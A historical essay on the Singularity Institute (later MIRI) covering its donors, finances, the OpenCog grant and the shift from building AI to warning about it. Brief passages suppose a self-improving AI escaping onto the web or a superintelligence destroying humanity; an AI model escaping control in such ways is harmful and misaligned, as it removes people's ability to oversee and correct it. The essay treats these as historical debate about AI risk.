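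Michael Anissimov, who had spoken for the institute at Yale as a volunteer, became advocacy director on 7 April. The job, part-time at first, involved representing the institute at conferences and writing for the public. On 1 June the institute named Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, as an associate researcher. According to the early Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, he was its second official researcher. He was probably also the Michael Wilson who had given the institute $200 that spring.

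The bulletin described the design of the seed AI as close to completion. It said that the development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and that suitable volunteers might be able to start work immediately. The theory of Friendliness was further behind, and the institute had a policy of not starting any project that might threaten humanity's existence until "it has been proven that the net result will be a positive one". In "Collective Volition", written the same month, Yudkowsky was far less confident about the AI. A donor who read only the bulletin would have thought the project was much nearer to starting than it was.

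Emerson's first publicity campaign was timed to the release of the film *I, Robot* on 16 July. Two days earlier, the institute launched a website, AsimovLaws.com, to question whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would make an AI moral. Emerson had asked volunteers to design the site, write for it and help it rank highly in search results. Slashdot linked to it, which gave the institute the kind of coverage Yudkowsky had wanted since he wrote the Plan.

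Michael Roy Ames, another volunteer, formed a Canadian branch in 2004 so that Canadian donors could claim tax relief. The Canada Revenue Agency recognised it as a charity.

### Donors before Thiel

Emerson's bulletin listed everyone who gave money in March and April 2004. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Five people gave between $10 and $150 a month, and two made single gifts of $200 each. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the nine donors gave $9,160 in total, more than three-quarters of it from Evans. At that rate the institute would have raised about $55,000 in a year. Evans kept giving, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now lists him among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

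Emerson also wanted major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts from other people. The money would pay Yudkowsky what Emerson called a subsistence salary, so that he could continue his work on Friendliness. Jason Joachim, a monthly donor, pledged the first $2,000. The appeal ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the Wikipedia article.

In October the institute set up an advisory board. Its first members were Nick Bostrom, who had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that a superintelligence would not necessarily be moral, and Christine Peterson, a vice-president of the Foresight Institute. Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, joined later that year. Board members did not have to work for the institute, but their names showed potential donors that people outside its circle took it seriously.

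### The move to California

On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. It existed mainly online, so the move mostly meant that Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara. Anissimov moved to Santa Clara in August and began working full-time.

According to the Wikipedia article, dozens of the institute's donors and supporters already lived in Silicon Valley. The Foresight Institute was in Palo Alto, and Yudkowsky had spoken at one of its gatherings in 2003. The institute also gave presentations at Stanford in 2005 on AI and existential risk. It therefore moved for a practical reason, which doesn't suggest a change in its aims.

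The disadvantage of Silicon Valley was its cost of living. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Brandon Reinhart, the prospective donor who had studied the institute's tax returns, advised it to consider moving somewhere cheaper because its researchers would probably have to accept low pay. Moving would have reduced salary costs but taken the institute away from its most likely donors.

### Peter Thiel

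The most important of these people was Peter Thiel, who had cofounded PayPal and, in 2004, become the first outside investor in Facebook. According to later accounts, he met Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005. If so, the move brought the institute its largest donor within a year.

For a fundraising campaign that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, Thiel promised to match donations to the institute dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. Timelines records that donors reached the limit, so the campaign raised $200,000 in two months, about 22 times what donors gave in March and April 2004. The offer also gave small donors a reason to contribute, because Thiel paid only when others did.

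Thiel joined the board of advisors on 13 February, six days before the campaign ended. Yudkowsky had feared a donor-controlled board when he wrote the Plan, but Thiel's position gave him no formal power over the institute. The governing board later came closer to what Yudkowsky had feared. In 2011 a commenter on Reinhart's post reported that it consisted of three major recent donors, Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, then the institute's president.

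Thiel's reasons for giving are less well documented than his donations. In talks in the 2020s, he remembered the institute of these years as a group that wanted to build AI and complained that it had since turned against the technology. He was speaking long after he had stopped supporting it and come to dislike its views. But Emerson's bulletin partly supports his memory, because it called an "upcoming software development project" the centrepiece of the institute's work. The institute presented Friendliness to its donors as a condition for building the AI, so a donor could reasonably have believed he was funding both.

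Thiel's interests went beyond AI, and in September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing, 35 times what he had just given the institute. Even so, the smaller sum made a large difference to the institute. The first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford in May 2006, had made the institute more widely known. A Fight Aging! post about the conference, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, credited Emerson with turning a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group, and called Thiel's support the culmination of that change.

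### Income and spending

The institute's annual tax returns (Forms 990) are public, but ProPublica's online collection of them, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, gives totals only from 2010 onward. In 2010 the institute took in $914,898 and spent $644,669. Its income was probably lower in each earlier year, since Reinhart thought 2010 was its best year yet for donations and the Summit's income had also been growing. Reinhart's notes on the returns, the type of form the institute filed, and the gifts it is known to have received narrow the range further.

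| Year | Income | Spending | Known staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Under $100,000 | Less than income | Yudkowsky, Emerson, Anissimov (part-time), Wilson |
| 2005 | Probably at least $135,000 | Probably about $63,000 less than income | The same four, with Anissimov full-time from August |
| 2006 | More than in 2005 | Less than income | At least Yudkowsky and Emerson |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | Less than income | At least Yudkowsky, Emerson and Goertzel |
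| 2008 | Probably under $915,000 | More than income | At least Yudkowsky, Emerson and Goertzel |

The staff column counts people with named posts, and Wilson may not have received a salary.

The institute's return for 2005 appears to contain a mistake. It implies a year-end balance of $165,284, but the next return begins with $95,105. The difference is close to the roughly $72,000 that the institute reported spending on its programmes in 2005, and Reinhart concluded that the institute had probably left most of this out of its total expenses. If the lower balance is correct, the institute's assets grew by about $63,000 during the year, from $32,450. It also spent at least $72,000, so its income must have been at least $135,000.

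Three people gave most of the donated money in 2007. Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart had expected to find many small donors and admitted that he had been quite wrong. The institute no longer depended on its founders, but losing even one of these three donors would have forced it to cut back. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that Thiel had given more than $100,000, which was true but well short of the total, since his match and his 2007 gift already came to $225,000.

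Much of the new money went to salaries. In 2006 the institute began paying Yudkowsky a salary instead of research grants. Its officers' total pay rose sharply that year, then fell in the following years while spending on programmes grew. Yudkowsky's pay rose by 20 per cent in 2008. The return for 2009 shows $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had included an extra month by mistake and that his salary had been roughly constant since 2008. If the $95,000 covered thirteen months, his annual salary was about $88,000, which would put his 2007 salary at about $73,000. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned more as a software developer in industry, but he no longer needed an appeal to fund a subsistence salary.

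The other large expense was the Summit, which cost $101,577 in 2007. Reinhart wrote that it was free until 2008, but *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) advertised tickets at $50 each. At that price, the institute would have had to sell more than 2,000 tickets to cover the Summit's cost. The institute kept the price low to attract a large audience, so donors were paying for publicity.

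The institute also used its larger income for other outreach. In 2007 it released an introductory video, started a blog and began a series of interviews, which it expanded the next year. In 2008 it started a summer intern programme. It spent more than it received that year, for the only time between 2002 and 2009, and Reinhart thought it was using up a surplus from 2007.

By the Plan's standards, the institute had reached the stage where it could afford Yudkowsky and one software developer, but it had not assembled the team of programmers that Emerson was recruiting in 2004. The AI code it helped pay for came from a project that someone else had designed.

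### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007. Despite Yudkowsky's efforts to change his mind, he still expected AI to develop gradually and wanted to learn by building it. At his company, Novamente, he was designing AI characters for virtual worlds such as *Second Life*. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2007) reported that these would be virtual babies or pets that could improve themselves as people played with and taught them. The magazine also asked what would keep such an AI from escaping onto the web if it became superintelligent but had the morals of a teenage boy.

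In 2008 the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Novamente contributed software and designs it had developed between 2001 and 2007. Google paid for 11 interns to work on OpenCog that summer through Summer of Code, its programme for student programmers. According to Timelines, Goertzel's work for the institute was limited to projects related to OpenCog, so his title did not put him in charge of Yudkowsky's research.

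The grant is hard to reconcile with what the institute had told its supporters. In 2004 it had promised not to start a potentially catastrophic project without proof that the result would be good. Four years later it was supporting a project that had no such proof and whose code anyone could copy and change. Yudkowsky was arguing at the time that engineers could not add safety to a finished mind. If OpenCog had succeeded before anyone worked out how to give it good goals, the institute would have helped create the danger it was warning about, and it could not have withdrawn the code.

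In a 2010 essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", Goertzel rejected the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of safety would probably end the human race. He had found no rigorous argument for it. He thought that researchers would develop a useful theory of AI ethics by building early systems and studying how they behaved, and that stopping this work because of speculative fears would be a serious mistake. In a 2012 paper, he and Joel Pitt, another OpenCog developer, argued that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee a friendly AI, but that builders could still improve the odds, and they discussed how an open project might do so.

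These explanations date from after the grant, but they are consistent with his long-standing preference for gradual development. His argument is strongest if early systems are too weak to be dangerous but similar enough to later ones that the lessons still apply. Later safety research on working systems has partly supported him. His case for open code is weaker, because a careless group can use published work as easily as a careful one.

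The grant can be defended because it brought the institute into contact with people who were trying to build AGI, in keeping with the aim of fostering a research community that it had added to its official mission in 2007. The institute could also have offered the weaker defence that OpenCog was nowhere near human-level intelligence. This was true in 2008, and OpenCog never got there, but it is strange to fund a project for a reason that holds only while the project falls short of its goal.

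The institute treated its own AI research differently. In the discussion of Reinhart's post, one commenter described Yudkowsky's work with his colleague Marcello Herreshoff as a separate "box" from the institute's other activities, and said people criticised Yudkowsky more often for being too secretive than for being careless. The institute was therefore supporting two incompatible approaches, one that kept AI work private until a theory was ready and another that published the code and expected experiments to lead to a theory.

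### Emerson's departure

Tyler Emerson left the institute in early 2009. Michael Vassar introduced himself as president on its blog on 16 February, and Anissimov became media director at about the same time. The institute gave OpenCog lower priority under Vassar, and Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010.

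## When the institute changed its mission

Accounts of the institute give different years for its change of mission, most often 2003 or 2005. They disagree partly because the evidence is patchy and partly because "change of mission" can refer to four different events. First, Yudkowsky admitted that a superintelligence might be dangerous. He later required its builders to make it Friendly, and later still refused to build one until he knew how to do that. Finally, the institute made the danger its main public message.

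### Changes in Yudkowsky's position

In December 1998, Yudkowsky conceded to Nick Bostrom that morality might not bind a superintelligence. He had that risk in mind when he founded the institute a year and a half later, so this admission cannot be what changed its mission.

The requirement came within months of the founding. Yudkowsky was writing about default goals for an AI by September 2000, and by April 2001 the institute's description of itself included Friendly AI. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed it just after seed AI, but still gave the long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the first AI to surpass humans. The requirement changed the machine's design, but the institute still planned to build it.

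Yudkowsky later dated his refusal to late 2002. The earliest clear sign of it from the time is his May 2003 reply to Bill Hibbard, where he compared building an AI without understanding its goals to suicide. The institute had made the refusal public by May 2004, when Emerson told donors in his bulletin that the theory of Friendly AI had to be "sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin".

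The bulletin also included a policy of not starting a dangerous project without proof that its "net result" would be positive. The word "net" left room for someone who still expected a nanowar to argue that a risky AI was better than none, and so would have a positive net result. Even so, the policy was much stricter than Yudkowsky's 2001 rule for deciding when to run an AI.

### The website

The institute's web pages from July 2000 would be the best evidence of its original mission, but the oldest archived copy of the site that Timelines lists is from 14 September, seven weeks after the incorporation. In those weeks Yudkowsky abandoned the open-source strategy and began to think about default goals, so a phrase about benevolence in that copy would not prove that the founders had used it in July.

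In a slightly older and much blunter message, dated 3 September, Yudkowsky said that the founders were there "to build the superintelligence". The surviving archive of the Extropians list dates from early November 2002, six years before he published his recollections, so it is unlikely that anyone altered the message to fit them.

The institute rewrote its website in October 2002. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced that it had taken down "An Introduction to the Singularity", which he called outdated, and replaced it with two new introductions and a section of 12 short articles. He now listed Friendly AI before seed AI, reversing the order he had used in April 2001. This is only slight evidence of a changed mission, and none of the titles he gave mentions a danger. If he later dated his doubts correctly, the institute published a new case for working towards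 the Singularity at about the time he was losing confidence in his approach to it.

The older language lasted at least another year and a half. In April 2004 a blogger quoted the institute's self-description in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, including the statement that the institute was "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The quoted passage contains neither "Friendly" nor "safe". It may well have been left over from October 2002, in which case the website no longer reflected Yudkowsky's views.

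### The tax forms

A charity has to state its main purpose on its annual tax return. Timelines gives the institute's wording for each period.

| Tax years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 to 2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, support new research and foster a research community |
| 2010 to 2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support research and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
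| 2013 to 2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice, and build one "as necessary" |

The word "Friendly" in the first row is good evidence of the institute's aims in 2001, but not of its aims at its founding in July 2000. A charity completes its return after the year it covers, and the ordinary deadline for a calendar year is 15 May of the next one. Yudkowsky announced the tax exemption on 8 April 2001 and released the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* ten days later. Timelines gives no filing date for the first return, but the institute could easily have written it that spring, when Yudkowsky had been working on Friendliness for more than half a year.

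Two earlier documents would be more useful: the articles of incorporation, which the founders had to file in Georgia in July 2000, and the institute's application for tax exemption, which had to describe what it planned to do. If "Friendly" appears in the articles, the requirement dates from the institute's founding. If it appears only in the application, the founders probably added it between the summer of 2000 and the following spring.

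The forms also don't reflect the refusal. The institute gave the same purpose for 2001, when it meant to start programming as soon as it had the money, and for 2004, when it had promised to wait for a theory. Under both plans it intended to create a Friendly AI. Whoever filled in the form may also have copied the previous year's answer.

The 2007 wording has the same timing problem, because the institute cannot have completed that return before the end of the year. However, it had used nearly the same words months earlier in an appeal to donors. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) carried an announcement from May of that year about a research programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems". The match also gives some independent support to Timelines, a later compilation that repeats the wrong launch date for the Singularitarian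 mailing list.

Over the four periods, building an AI went from the whole purpose to the last item on a list. Human survival first appeared in the purpose for 2010. A reader relying only on the forms would date the change to 2007 or later, several years after Yudkowsky himself changed his mind.

### Founding texts in later versions

Revised copies create a similar problem for the Plan and the Principles. The surviving Principles date from the day after the draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, and the copy of the Plan dates from six days later, 25 April 2001, when Yudkowsky last modified it. A mention of Friendly AI in either text therefore shows what he thought that spring, and could have been written as much as sixteen months after the date usually given for the document.

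Yudkowsky's e-mailed announcements are safer evidence because he could not revise them after sending them. On 1 January 2000 he described the Plan as a way to reach the Singularity by using open-source development "to spark the creation of an AI industry". The revised copy of the Plan marks this strategy as abandoned.

In the archived copy of Emerson's e-mail bulletin of May 2004, the links and addresses use a domain name that the institute adopted in 2013, so someone evidently replaced the old name throughout. This does not affect the bulletin's meaning, but a historian using it to date the institute's vocabulary would have to check whether anyone had changed anything else.

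### What donors heard

The bulletin is the best place to see the old and new missions side by side. Emerson included an extract from the institute's list of frequently asked questions, which gave the original argument for choosing AI over brain implants: "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence". The extract then presented Friendly AI as the way to protect the Singularity's "integrity". The list had first gone online in October 2002, so this passage may also have been left over from earlier.

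Elsewhere in the bulletin, Emerson added a qualifying word almost every time he mentioned the goal. He wrote of a safe, Friendly or beneficial singularity and of "responsible intelligence enhancement". The institute had been "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" and was now "solely pursuing a beneficial singularity". He also pointed readers to a new page on why Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, was bad for Friendly AI research. But he ended with the benefits, including help in preventing and treating Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. A donor would have learned that the institute wanted to build a good AI and that this needed care, but would have had little sense that AI was likely to kill everyone.

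The institute's campaign tied to the film *I, Robot* that summer came closer to a warning, since it was named "3 Laws Unsafe". But it criticized only one popular safeguard, and it invited the public to think about how to make an AI moral. In 2005 the institute's representatives spoke on AI and existential risk at Stanford and two other events. Reinhart's *SIAI* lists these talks among the institute's milestones.

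By 2007 the institute described its role differently. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) quoted its appeal for a $400,000 matching challenge, forty times the sum Emerson had asked major donors to match in 2004. In 2000 the founders had said that they would build the superintelligence themselves. The 2007 appeal began with a prediction that "humanity will likely create a powerful artificial intelligence" in the coming decades, and the institute said it existed to confront this challenge, "the opportunity and the risk". This message was more cautious, and many more people could support it, because a donor did not have to believe that a small charity would build the first superintelligence.

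The publicity for that year's Singularity Summit was just as balanced. Emerson promised a discussion of the "promise and peril" of advanced AI and called the institute an organisation for the study of "safe advanced AI". Journalists were more interested in the peril. Bailey (2007) opened his report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, by asking whether a superintelligence would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute.

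By June 2010, outsiders were describing the institute mainly as an effort to reduce the danger from AI. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave its mission as "lowering the risks" of creating an AI far more able than humans. The writer knew the institute only from two blogs and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar, so the post probably reflects the impression that the institute and its supporters were giving at the time. Danger therefore became the institute's leading message gradually between 2004 and 2010, and no single appeal marks the change.

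### How far to trust the recollections of 2008

Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of the refusal in essays he published in the autumn of 2008. The essays made him look bad, and they contain the kind of detail that people seldom invent, such as the science fiction story that led him to the idea of an optimization process.

These accounts also have clear weaknesses. He wrote them about six years after the events, without rereading his old work, and was unsure even of the year. He was also writing for a series about how to think, in which his mistakes served as lessons. That may have made the mistakes easier to admit, since they showed readers how far he had come, and it may have led him to present several years of gradual doubt as a sudden realization.

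Messages from 1998 to 2001 mostly support Yudkowsky's account where they overlap with it, but none from late 2002 records the realization itself. On 9 December 2002 he still preferred AI to enhancing human intelligence, and in April 2003 he was looking for programmers. Both facts fit his account, since he meant to build the AI once he had a theory, but they would fit equally well if he had changed his mind a few months later. The evidence from the time supports a date no later than May 2003, and only his memory places the realization in 2002.

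### Where the 2005 date came from

Readers who looked up the institute in the early 2010s might not have learned that its mission had ever changed. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article from that April, opens with the statement that the organisation was founded in 2000 "to develop safe artificial intelligence software" and to raise awareness of AI's dangers and benefits. That was a fair summary of the institute's work in 2011, but the article's editors presented it as the original mission.

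A later version, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, corrected this but introduced a new problem. The copy is undated but comes from after the 2013 name change. It states that Yudkowsky founded the organisation to accelerate AI, but that it had "focused since 2005" on the risks. The usual citation for the 2005 date is Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, which *The New Yorker* published in November 2015, so it probably entered the article after that.

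The institute moved to California in February 2005, and people often mention the move and the new focus together. Writers may have used the move to date the change of purpose, which was gradual and has no exact date. The talks at Stanford are some evidence that the institute began to warn new audiences in person in 2005. But it had published its policy of waiting for proof in 2004, and it kept the same purpose on its tax form until 2007. Nothing known from 2005 suggests that the institute adopted a different aim.

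The institute itself gives an earlier date, "around 2003". In MIRI's January 2024 mission and strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence "entails greater-than-human morality". When Yudkowsky first looked into Friendly AI, he found that he had been completely wrong, and the institute shifted its focus.

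This date fits the evidence much better than 2005 if the shift means the refusal to build AI without a solution. But Bourgon merged that refusal with an earlier change, Yudkowsky's first look into Friendly AI in 2000 and 2001, after which he still wanted to build AI quickly. Bourgon also left out nanotechnology, which was the more urgent reason for speed in 2000 because Yudkowsky's faith in a moral superintelligence was already weakening.

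Bourgon also wrote that the goal had "throughout its history" been to make the long-term future go well, and that only the approach had varied. This is broadly true, because the founders hurried to save humanity. But almost any well-meaning organisation could say the same after reversing its policy, and in this case the approach could have killed people.

### The story in the 2020s

MIRI announced in the same update that it now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which the principle of Nonsuppression had ruled out in 2000. In a footnote, Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, thought people should enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading, and leave aligning AI to the resulting smarter minds. The Plan had ranked uploading behind AI because uploading would take too long. Bourgon presented changing course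 in this way as a habit worth keeping, and wrote that if an old belief turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it. One reader praised the institute's "impressive epistemic humility".

The founding story has mattered more since September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably destroy humanity. Readers who cannot judge the technical case may look at Yudkowsky's record instead and can draw opposite conclusions from it.

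Sympathetic readers see the change as an honest correction. Yudkowsky had wanted to bring about the Singularity since he was 16, and had built his reputation and livelihood on the plan. He gave up the quick version of it because of an argument, without an accident or public scandal forcing him to, and then described his mistake in detail. To these readers, his early enthusiasm also shows that his later caution was not merely a fear of technology.

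Sceptical readers see Yudkowsky as certain both before and after the institute changed its mission. In September 2000 he claimed to know the best course, and added that the purpose of debate was to choose what to do, "not to impress the world with how uncertain you're pretending to be". He was wrong about the course and the dates he predicted, and a recent online archive of failed AI predictions includes those dates. Peter Thiel's complaint that the institute turned against the technology draws on the same history.

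Yudkowsky did change his mind, but more slowly than the sympathetic account suggests. Bostrom had given him the main objection in December 1998, and Billy Brown had called a self-enhancing AI extremely dangerous the same year. Yudkowsky took about four years to accept the conclusion, and he says one of his own ideas finally persuaded him. This suggests he can abandon a position he cares about, though perhaps not quickly when someone else points out the flaw.

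The sceptics are right that Yudkowsky's confidence in 2000 was unjustified, and it is reasonable to discount his confidence now. How much this matters depends on what he is asking for. In 2000 he wanted to start a machine that nobody could have stopped if he was wrong. Governments could end the halt to AI development he now wants, although if he is wrong it would still do serious harm, including deaths that a well-designed AI might have prevented.
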